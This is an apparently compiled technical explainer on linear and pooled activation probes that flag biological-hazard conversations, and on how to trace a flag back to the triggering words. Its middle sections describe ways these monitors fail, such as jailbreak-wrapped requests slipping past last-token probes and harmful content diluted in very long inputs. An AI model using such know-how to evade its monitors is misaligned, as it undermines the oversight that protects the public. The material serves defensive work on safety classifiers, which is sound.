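# Locating the text that triggers a biological-hazard probe in a language model

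## What a biological-hazard probe measures and what its flag leaves out

A biological-hazard probe is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and flags conversations about dangerous biology, such as requests for help with making a biological weapon. Its input is the numbers that the language model computes while processing the conversation, not the text itself. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and flags the conversation if the total is high enough. AI companies use such probes largely because they require little extra computation, since the language model computes the numbers anyway.

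A biological-hazard probe's flag doesn't identify the words that triggered it. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation, or an engineer who suspects a false alarm, usually wants that information.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens. A token is often a whole word, but a long or rare word may become several tokens. The model assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In current models, a hidden state typically holds thousands of numbers.

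A layer has two main parts, attention and a small neural network called an MLP. Attention carries information from one position to another. For example, at the word "it", attention can bring in information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP works on each position separately. Most probes read the residual stream, but *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) got better results by reading attention or MLP outputs directly.

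Attention in these models is causal, so each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. The monitoring system in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) depends on this property to score a reply while the model is still producing it. Causality also means that two texts with the same first ten tokens have the same hidden states at those ten positions, whatever follows. The hidden state at a token can hold information from any earlier token as well as from the token itself.

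### The linear probe

A linear probe turns one hidden state into one number:

z = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Training sets w and b, which then stay fixed. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses the same formula to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model processes.

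The result z, the token score, can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1, with z = 0 mapping to 0.5. The classifier then returns 1 if the sigmoid value exceeds a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise (notation from Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

An example with invented numbers, and a hidden state of only three entries, shows all the arithmetic there is. Let h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and b = −0.5. Then

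z = (0.8 × 2.0) + (0.3 × −1.0) + (−1.0 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3

and σ(0.3) is about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5 the probe flags this token. With a threshold of 0.9 it does not, since that would take a z of about 2.2.

The sum divides the score exactly among the entries of the hidden state. The first entry contributed 1.6, and the other two lowered the total. But the sum doesn't show which words in the text produced those entries. Finding the phrase that made the first entry large requires working back through the model's computation, which ran through many layers and may have drawn on every earlier token.

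Real probes differ from the example mainly in size. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe built at Anthropic that reads all layers at once by joining their hidden states into one long list. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the probe has about 188,000 weights and, by their estimate, needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Using a separate four-billion-parameter language model as the classifier would need around eight billion.

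### What the training data teaches the probe to flag

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on roughly 70,000 prompts in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Half were attempts to obtain information about constructing biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude models wrote all of them, following a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The researchers then altered many of the prompts, for instance by translating them or wrapping them in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

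So the probe learned whatever separates the two halves of that dataset, which is close to "dangerous biology" but not identical to it. For example, the constitution also restricted teaching the model new ciphers, so a high score may have nothing to do with biology. A sigmoid value of 0.57 also doesn't mean a 57% chance of harm, because half the training prompts were harmful and the share in real traffic is far smaller.

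The label matters even more for locating the trigger, because it doesn't mark which words are harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues label each exchange, a user's message together with the model's reply, as harmful or harmless as a whole. But the probe has to score every token, because it runs while the model is writing its reply, and He and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between training and use. They point out that most tokens in a harmful exchange are benign.

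Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exchanges that open with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns harmful. Because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, the hidden states in the shared opening are identical, yet they are labelled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other. A simple training objective can do no better than score this harmless text 0.5. Their own objective avoids this by giving little weight to tokens that already score low. Even so, the token scores remain a by-product of learning to classify whole exchanges, and the labels do not require them to peak on the words a human would underline.

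The score also does not necessarily reveal the model's own thinking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, notes that being able to decode a property from hidden states does not by itself establish that the model uses that property. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, is therefore generous in likening the information in the probe to Claude's "gut intuitions".

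### Two-stage deployment

Anthropic's system uses a probe to score every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task, which takes more compute than the probe. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's, so the system does not refuse a request based on the probe alone. The probe covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

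Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It was a shadow deployment, in which a new system normally runs on live traffic without deciding what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the refusal rate of the whole system was 0.05%. Per 100,000 queries that is about 5,500 escalations and 50 refusals, or one refusal for every 110 escalations. (Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the two come to almost the same thing.)

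The probe's threshold is deliberately lenient, because a needless escalation uses only a little computing time, while a needless refusal leaves the user without an answer. A flag therefore roughly means "worth a second look", and explaining the flag explains the escalation. It would explain only part of a refusal, since the second classifier supplies nearly half the weight in the final score, and its score needs a separate explanation.

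Newer deployment figures do not isolate a probe. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model together. The safeguards handed flagged requests to a less capable model, including most requests about biology and chemistry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that retraining the classifier had cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Neither announcement gives an escalation rate or specifies whether the system includes a probe.

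Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying them on Claude, but both cases concern cyberattacks. The December 2025 figures appear to be the latest public ones for a probe that covers biology.

### How to measure a probe's accuracy

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random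 guessing gives 0.5.

An important weakness of AUROC here is that it gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including those at which no company would operate. In a hypothetical set of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false flags and at most 100 true ones. Performance at false-positive rates above 10% is irrelevant in practice, yet those rates make up nine tenths of the range over which AUROC averages.

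Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use log-space AUROC. They plot the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measure the area under the curve only between 0.1% and 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They prefer this to reporting the true-positive rate at one false-positive rate because a single point is too noisy. If the area is scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, log-space AUROC is the average true-positive rate across this logarithmic range. Random guessing then scores about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUROC, so readers cannot compare the two measures directly.

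The choice of measure can change how two probes compare. He and colleagues compared their own probe with the design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* on biology test sets, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 98.21% and 97.40%, but the log-space figures were 82.15% and 65.35%.

The choice of harmless text matters at least as much. The same probe by He and colleagues scored 96.00% in log-space AUROC when the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, but 68.29% on a set of only biological conversations, some of which violated policy. Another design they tested dropped from 93.41% to 19.58%. Weapons requests are easier to tell apart from everyday chat than from harmless biology, and most of the false alarms that need explaining come from harmless biology.

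All of these measures grade whole exchanges. A probe could have a perfect AUROC while its highest token score always fell on a comma.

### Why anyone wants the triggering words

One reason to locate the text that triggers a probe is to save reviewers time. Exchanges in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear datasets of He and colleagues average about 3,000 tokens, and a reviewer given only a flag has to read the whole exchange. A case from August 2026 illustrates the work involved. Anthropic had found that its biological-weapon filters had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it used a language model to search them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the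 remaining 62 in full, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Those flags came from a prompted model rather than a probe, but reviewing a probe's flags requires the same kind of reading, and a pointer to the right paragraph would shorten it.

Finding flaws in the training data is another reason, and the evidence for it is stronger. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes for planted instructions. A standard probe flagged a median 80% of "clean twins" and 98% of "look-alikes", two kinds of harmless example matched to the attacks. Adding such examples to the training data lowered the rates to 17% and 11% in applications included in the probe's training. A better classifier trained on the old data still flagged most of the harmless examples, so the improvement came from the data. The usual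 evaluation didn't reveal the problem, since every version scored close to 1.00 on it. A developer who could see that the standard probe was reacting to the surrounding conversation would have had a reason to look for those examples.

Knowing which words triggered the probe also helps in choosing a repair. For Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, then produced new training data and retrained. That approach suits a classifier that draws the line between harmful and benign uses in the wrong place. If a single alarming term in a harmless text is enough to raise the flag, more data may not fully fix the problem. He and colleagues observe that the earlier Anthropic probe had already trained on plenty of harmless technical text, and they attribute such false flags partly to how the probe combines token scores into a single decision.

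### Where the score is high, and what made it high

Asking which words triggered the flag combines two questions: at which positions the probe's score is high, and which input words made it high there. The readout position is the position at which the probe reads a hidden state. A source token is an input token whose content contributed to that hidden state. It can be the token at the readout position, but often need not be.

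In a hypothetical example, a home baker asks, "My yeast is two years old. Can I still use it?" A poorly trained probe gives high scores to any talk of using microbes, and it flags each token that scores above zero. The table gives invented scores at six positions, next to the scores for the same question about paint.

| Position | Score with "yeast" | Score with "paint" |
|---|---|---|
| My | −4.5 | −4.5 |
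| yeast / paint | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| old | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| use | −0.4 | −3.9 |
| it | 0.9 | −3.7 |
| ? | 0.7 | −3.8 |

The score peaks at "it". A token map, which colours each token by its score, would show "it" and the question mark in the strongest colours and "yeast" in a paler one. But "it" also appears in the question about paint, where it scores −3.7. The two texts differ by only one word, ten tokens earlier, so that word accounts for the gap of 4.6 at "it". The peak comes late because the hidden state at "yeast" cannot reflect the words that follow, including "use". The position of "it" is the first one after the model has processed both the microbe and the plan to use it.

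The numbers are made up, but one type of probe has the same separation by design. The suffix probes of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add a fixed instruction to the end of every prompt, asking the model whether the text contains harmful biological information. They read the hidden state only at the instruction's last token. The user doesn't write that token, and it is always the same, so any difference in score between two prompts must come from earlier tokens. These probes performed about as well as the ones that score every token of the prompt.

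Causal attention narrows the search because a source token cannot come after the readout position. But a flag near the end of a 3,000-token exchange still has nearly 3,000 candidate source tokens.

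## Choosing a probe whose token scores can be read

Developers train a biological-hazard probe on labels for whole exchanges, but an analyst who wants to explain a flag needs a score for each token. Several methods can produce token scores from exchange labels. The choice of method often matters more for interpreting the scores than for detection, because two probes can flag nearly the same exchanges and still score the tokens very differently.

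The simplest way is to copy the exchange's label onto each of its tokens and train the probe to predict that label at every position. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is binary cross-entropy. If p is the sigmoid of the token score, the penalty is −ln p when the label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a harmless opening shared by one harmful and one harmless exchange, p is the same in both, and the average penalty at each token is

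L = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. A value of 0.05, which most readers would find more fitting for harmless text, gives a loss of 1.52. If a share q of exchanges with this opening turned harmful, the loss would be smallest at p = q.

At each token, a probe trained this way estimates how often exchanges that start like this one are labeled harmful. This forecast may help to stop a reply early, but it is a poor guide to which tokens are harmful. If harmful training exchanges happened to open with "Good morning" more often than harmless ones, the greeting would get a higher score.

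### Pooling rules and what they do to token scores

Many probes instead use a pooling rule, which combines the token scores z₁, z₂ and so on into one score S. Training compares only S with the label, so what an individual token score means depends on the pooling rule.

A last-token probe sets S equal to the score at the final token. Training uses only that position, so a token map made with such a probe also applies the probe at positions it wasn't trained on.

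A mean probe averages the scores over all T tokens:

S = (z₁ + z₂ + … ) / T

Each token contributes exactly zₜ/T to the exchange's score, and these contributions add up to the whole score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses this property to draw heatmaps of individual tokens. But because the probe is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same number as scoring the average hidden state. Training therefore fits only averages and does not reward the probe for putting high scores on the right words.

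A softmax probe takes a weighted average in which high scores get more weight:

S = Σ uₜzₜ, with uₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A token that scores 3 points higher than another gets 20 times its weight, so a few tokens can supply nearly all of S. A map of the product uₜzₜ is better than a map of the raw scores, which would understate how much those few tokens contribute.

An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it computes the weights separately from the scores, using a second set of trained numbers v and c:

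S = Σ aₜzₜ, with aₜ = exp(qₜ) / Σ exp(qⱼ) and qₜ = v·hₜ + c

Every token now has two numbers, a score and a weight. A token can score very high and contribute almost nothing because its weight is tiny, so a token map that leaves out the weights can highlight the wrong text. Because the weights add up to 1 across the whole text, adding a paragraph at the end changes the contribution of every earlier token.

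A rolling-window attention probe applies the same weighting inside a short window, and then takes the highest window:

rₜ = Σ aⱼzⱼ / Σ aⱼ, summing over the w tokens that end at position t

S = the largest rₜ

Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens. The score S comes entirely from one window, so it can always be traced to a specific place in the text. However, their version first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, so the score can't be split exactly among the entries of the hidden state, as it can with a linear probe.

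Some pooling rules leave no token scores to display. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on forecasting models, describes one that pools hidden states by their covariance, which measures how their entries vary together across positions. The resulting probe score cannot be written as a sum of separate token scores.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules' results can differ. Both texts have 100 tokens, most of which score −2. The first text has a single token at +4. The second has a run of 16 adjacent tokens at +1.5, somewhere in the middle.

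| Pooling rule | One token at +4 | 16 tokens at +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Mean | −1.94 | −1.44 |
| Softmax | 2.82 | 1.02 |
| Highest token | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Highest 16-token average | −1.63 | 1.50 |
| Average of the eight highest 16-token averages | −1.63 | 1.06 |

With a threshold of zero, the last-token and mean probes flag neither text. The softmax rule and the highest-token rule flag both, and score the text with one odd token higher. Only the two window rules flag the sustained passage without also flagging the text with one odd token.

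The best pooling rule for detection depends on where the evidence is in the text. Bajwa and Poesio compared pooling rules on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested probes on recognising high-stakes conversations, in which the evidence is spread through the text. On real conversations unlike the training data, the best mean probe had an AUROC of 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the two last-token probes about 0.69. They also tested probes on detecting sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words, and a last-token probe had the highest AUROC, 0.879. The mean probes had the lowest because they averaged the one informative word with the shared template.

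Biological-hazard exchanges run to thousands of tokens, and the evidence usually appears in only some passages. He and colleagues found that a mean probe on the model Gemma 2 had a log-space AUROC of 26.12% on their set of purely biological conversations, compared with 73.14% for a softmax probe.

A probe that classifies whole texts accurately can also give poor running scores. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained four probes on Qwen2.5-32B to detect harmful replies in general. They tested each probe on complete replies and then while the model was writing, where the first score above a threshold raised an alarm.

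| Probe | AUROC on complete replies | Harmful replies caught during writing | Safe replies with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Rolling window | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

The last-token and rolling-window probes perform almost equally well on complete replies. While a reply is still being written, the last-token probe misses over four times as many harmful replies as the rolling-window probe and raises more than eight times as many false alarms. The right-hand columns are therefore the relevant ones for reading scores in the middle of a text, but they do not show that the alarm comes at the right words. The rolling-window probe's median first alarm came 14% of the way through the reply, and the researchers note that harmful content may or may not have appeared by then.

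### Why a last-token probe makes a misleading token map

One way to get token scores is to run a working last-token probe at every position and colour the text by the result. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this on three models. Doda trained the probes on the hidden state at the final token of plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts, which covered harmful requests in general, not just biology. The probes detected about 95% of new plainly harmful prompts. When the same requests were inside jailbreak prompts, detection fell to between 64% and 87%, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones.

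Doda then ran the same probes over the earlier tokens of the jailbreak prompts they had missed. He could locate the original request by matching its tokens in 279 of the 696 missed prompts. In all 279, the probe scored above its threshold somewhere within the request but below it at the last token. He concludes that the probe could detect the evidence earlier in the prompt but no longer could by the last token. Consistent with this reading, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* notes that one hidden state contains information from preceding tokens in a compressed and filtered form, so pooling can recover a signal that no single position retains.

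Taking the highest score over all tokens made the probes flag every jailbreak prompt, but also every safe prompt in XSTest. On Llama 3.1 8B, those safe prompts averaged 0.229 at their last token and 0.998 at their highest-scoring token.

This second result weakens the first. If every safe prompt contains a token above the threshold, finding one in a harmful request is not very informative. A more useful measure would be how often a stretch of the same length in a safe prompt crosses the threshold. Doda warns that high scores at intermediate tokens are not reliable on their own. This is probably because the probe was trained only on final tokens, and hidden states in the middle of a sentence differ from those in ways unrelated to harm.

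Better evidence that the earlier positions hold usable information comes from another test in the same paper. Doda compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences that switch between a few unobserved states. He fitted one to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts, again without using any jailbreaks. He then scored a new prompt by how much better the harmful model explained its sequence of hidden states:

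s = (1/T) × [ln P(sequence under the harmful model) − ln P(sequence under the harmless model)]

This recovered between 90% and 95% of the jailbreak prompts that the last-token probes had missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of XSTest. It beat the last-token probes on both measures, so the useful information was in how the hidden states changed over the whole prompt. Making the probe larger did not reliably help. When Doda widened the probe's internal layer from 64 to 1,024 units, jailbreak detection improved on two models and got worse on the third.

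A last-token probe can still be a good detector, but an analyst who has only such a probe should treat its scores at other positions as uncalibrated and not apply the threshold chosen for the last token to them.

### Sliding windows and a weighted loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training of their *Constitutional Classifiers++* probe in two ways to make its scores usable at every position. First, they average the token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

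mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One odd token then cannot raise the score much unless its own score is extreme. (In deployment, a running average that needs less memory replaces the window.)

Second, they apply the exchange's label at every window, but weight the penalties so that high-scoring windows count most:

L = Σ uₜ × BCE(y, σ(mₜ)), with uₜ = exp(mₜ/θ) / Σ exp(mⱼ/θ)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from above, and y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The temperature θ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring windows. As θ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring window counts, and as it grows large, all windows count equally. The researchers set it to 1.

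Suppose a harmful exchange has a harmless opening of 1,000 windows that score −4, followed by a harmful passage of 50 windows that score +2. With equal weights, the opening would get 95% of the weight, and training would mostly push its scores up. With the softmax weights, the opening's share is 1,000e⁻⁴ / (1,000e⁻⁴ + 50e²), or just under 5%, so its scores can stay low while adding little to the penalty. At least one window in a harmful exchange must still score high to bring the penalty down, because the weights always add up to 1.

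The same weights have the opposite effect on a harmless exchange. If 1,000 windows score −4 and one scores +2, that one window gets 29% of the weight, and training pushes its score down strongly. This asymmetry is deliberate, since a single false flag is enough to stop a reply. The researchers considered weighting by the size of the score regardless of sign, but rejected this because it would penalise confident low scores in the part of a harmful exchange before any harm appears.

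To find out which changes helped, they trained versions of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measured the share of attacks that got through. Either change alone let fewer attacks through than neither, and both together let through the fewest. The 16-token window was about optimal, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. They also tried training on the highest score so far in the exchange, which matches deployment more closely, but this did worse than the weighted loss. They suggest this may be because such a loss adjusts the probe through only one position at a time.

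For reading token scores, this training is clearly better than that of a last-token or mean probe because it fits the scores at every position after the first few and is meant to produce low scores on harmless openings. However, it constrains the average over 16 tokens rather than each token's score, so one token can score very high if its neighbours score low. It therefore makes sense to highlight phrases of about a dozen words. The labels also cover whole exchanges, so a peak may come two sentences after the harmful words. The experiment measured how many attacks were stopped, so its results don't show where the peaks fell.

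The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the researchers' small language-model classifiers did, which is a practical reason to want a different design for biology.

### Requiring several high windows

He and colleagues argue that the softmax weights are part of the problem. Exponential weights concentrate on the top window, so training can succeed by finding one alarming term per harmful exchange, and the resulting probe reacts to that term in harmless text too. They keep the 16-token windows but replace the weighted loss with top-K pooling:

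S = the average of the K highest values of mₜ

The probe uses K = 8, so an exchange's score depends on its eight highest-scoring windows. These must all be high for a harmful exchange to get a high score, and must stay low for a harmless exchange to get a low one.

They add a penalty on harmless exchanges for uneven scores. Each window gets a weight pₜ = σ(mₜ/2), which is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones. With μ as the weighted average of the window scores, the penalty is their weighted variance:

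V = Σ pₜ(mₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

The full loss is BCE(y, σ(S)) + 0.01 × (1 − y) × V. The factor (1 − y) removes the penalty for harmful exchanges, where the evidence may appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up. In tests on chemical weapons data, applying the penalty to all exchanges gave worse results than applying it only to harmless ones.

The biology results on Llama 3.1 8B separate the two changes.

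| Method | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sliding window with weighted loss | 65.35% |
| Sliding window with weighted loss, plus the variance penalty | 68.99% |
| Top-K windows | 78.83% |
| Top-K windows, plus the variance penalty | 82.15% |
| Fine-tuned language-model classifier | 82.40% |

Most of the improvement comes from the pooling, which adds 13 points, while the penalty adds about 3 more. On Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the pooling added 17 and 12 points and the penalty about 3 and 2. The biology figures have no error margins, but in the equivalent chemistry test, repeated training runs on Llama had a standard deviation of over 2 points. The penalty's benefit on any single model could therefore be chance, though it improved results on all three. The probe has 262,000 parameters, whereas fine-tuning the classifier it was compared with adds about 90 million.

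Under the top-K formula, a single token with an extreme enough score could raise all eight top windows, even though the name suggests evidence from eight different places. A window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, and any token that isn't near the ends of the text belongs to 16 windows. In the invented example above, where the other tokens score −2, the single token would have to score above +30. The researchers describe the variance penalty as favouring a coherent span, but it doesn't require the evidence to be in one place, since shuffling the windows would leave it unchanged. It does flatten the scores on harmless text. The researchers found that window scores varied less than with the weighted loss, in harmful exchanges as well as harmless ones.

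The choice of K is also a compromise. Raising K from 4 to 8 improved accuracy, but raising it to 16 lowered accuracy, probably because most of the extra windows were irrelevant.

Of the designs here with published biology results, this one looks like the best starting point for a token map. It is linear, so each window score divides exactly into 16 token scores. Its training covers every position, and it depends less on isolated spikes. However, its maps have lower resolution, so a false alarm is more likely to appear as a broad raised area than as one obvious word.

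### Longer contexts and other shifts

A probe can have readable scores on test data and lose them when the input changes. Kramár and colleagues studied this for the cyberattack probes behind Google's deployment. They trained on 3,175 mostly short examples and tested on harmless and harmful prompts padded to enormous length, more than 900,000 tokens on average for the harmless ones. These are the error rates for some of the designs they compared:

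| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Running average, then highest value | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest token for each of 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The arithmetic of pooling explains most of this. In a mean, one token in 900,000 contributes almost nothing. The attention probe shares a total weight of 1 among all tokens, so a very long text can dilute a passage in the same way. (The paper says at one point that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs, but its own results for this probe show no false alarms and a great many misses.)

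Rules that take a maximum have the reverse problem, since each extra token is another chance of a false spike. Suppose each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike. A 3,000-token exchange would then have a 0.3% chance of a false flag, and a 900,000-token exchange would have a 59% chance. An analyst can therefore expect the highest-scoring token in a very long document to look alarming by chance alone.

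Training on long prompts solved the problem for the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe achieved most of the same improvement when trained only on short examples. It did less well on other changes in the test data, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten. No design was best on every test set, and the researchers conclude that even a good architecture needs varied training data.

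It is unclear how well these results carry over to biology. When He and colleagues built their own version of the rolling-window attention probe and trained it on biology data, its log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 56.50%, well below the sliding-window probe's 65.35%. On Gemma 2, the rolling-window probe did better, with 73.20% against 70.53%. Developers can use published rankings to choose which designs to try, but they still have to compare those designs on the model and traffic in question.

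### Which layer and which activations to read

There is no standard layer for a probe. Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. Bajwa and Poesio searched all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the best layer depended on the task. It was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations. They suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Biological hazard depends on both topic and purpose, so the middle or later layers may be best for it, but this extrapolates from three other tasks. The choice may also not matter much, since accuracy for deception was nearly perfect on Bajwa and Poesio's training data anywhere from layer 11 to layer 20.

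Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid the choice by reading all layers. That version let through about 1.4% of attacks, the lowest rate in their comparison, and using fewer layers was consistently worse. The score of an all-layer probe still splits exactly, into one part for each layer:

z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b

It is hard to tell from the separate parts at which layer the evidence arose. Whatever layer 10 adds to the residual stream, for example, stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so it can enter the probe's score many times with different signs. A single-layer probe is easier to read.

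He et al. used their top-K probe to compare the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. The residual stream was never the best choice, but on biology the gap was small. Attention outputs did best there for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, beating the residual stream by 1.5 and 2.4 points of log-space AUROC, and MLP outputs did best for Qwen3, beating it by 3.6 points. On chemistry, MLP outputs did best on all three models, by 7 to 12 points.

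These options also differ in what a high score at a token means. An attention output carries information mostly from earlier tokens, so a high score on it may reflect little about the word at that position. The residual stream also includes the word itself, and it is easier to trace because it is a plain sum. Where the gap in accuracy is only a point or two, an analyst could reasonably deploy the more accurate probe and train a second one on the residual stream for explanations. The second probe would explain only its own scores, which may differ from the deployed probe's, so it would be worth checking first that the two agree on the flagged exchange.

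### Labelling the harmful words directly

All of these objectives are meant to produce token scores from labels for whole exchanges. The alternative is to label the words. The best-developed example concerns hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark every name, date, citation and similar item in a model's answers as supported or unsupported. Each token inside a marked span took the span's label, and tokens outside any span counted as harmless. This removes the problem with the shared opening, because the opening gets the same label wherever it occurs.

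Even these labels are coarser than the errors. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and insisting on a high score for "born" would teach the probe something false. So the researchers combined two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) × (token penalties) + ω × (span penalties)

The token penalty compares every token with its label, giving tokens inside a span ten times the weight of those outside. The span penalty uses only the highest-scoring token in each span. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from the token penalty to the span penalty. The probe first learns roughly where to respond, and can then concentrate on the most informative token. By the end, tokens outside the spans no longer affect the loss, so their low scores depend on earlier training.

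A linear probe trained this way on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.87 for telling supported items from unsupported ones. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught about 65% of the unsupported items. These figures measure whether the probe scores the right items within a text, which no exchange-level test does. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better detection with a small neural network than with a linear probe, but the network's score lacks the exact arithmetic that makes a linear score easy to break down.

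Label quality limits the result. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 sampled spans. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Harmful content is harder to label than false facts, because there is usually nothing to look up. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which trains a monitor to stop harmful replies early, describes several attempts to label it word by word. One compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and under an uncensored one. Another had GPT-4o mini mark words by deleting them until the text was harmless. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found neither method reliable. They settled on a rule that labels every word in a harmful reply as harmful except function words such as "the" and "of". This rule performed best in their tests,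 but it mostly reproduces the label of the whole reply, so it would not help much in finding the phrase that makes the reply harmful.

Obeso and colleagues found that some factual errors have no single item to mark, because every name in the sentence is real and only the connection between them is false. Their labelling sometimes marked a whole clause in such cases. A dangerous biology request can likewise consist of ordinary terms that are alarming only together. Labelling is harder still when an early word becomes significant only because of a later sentence. The word's hidden state contains no information about later text, so training the probe to score it as harmful would also raise the word's score in harmless texts.

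Span labels may therefore be more useful for checking a probe than for training it. A few hundred exchanges in which biologists have marked the decisive passages could not replace 70,000 training prompts, but they would be enough to measure how often a probe's highest-scoring window overlaps a marked passage or follows shortly after it. They would also be enough to compare two probes that look equally good on whole exchanges.

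## Scoring each token and tracing the flag through smoothing and pooling

To explain a flag, an analyst first recomputes the token scores for the flagged exchange, then works out how smoothing and pooling turned them into the final score that passed the threshold. Recomputing the token scores is mostly routine, but a mistake can change the scores or highlight the wrong words.

### From a flagged exchange to a map of words

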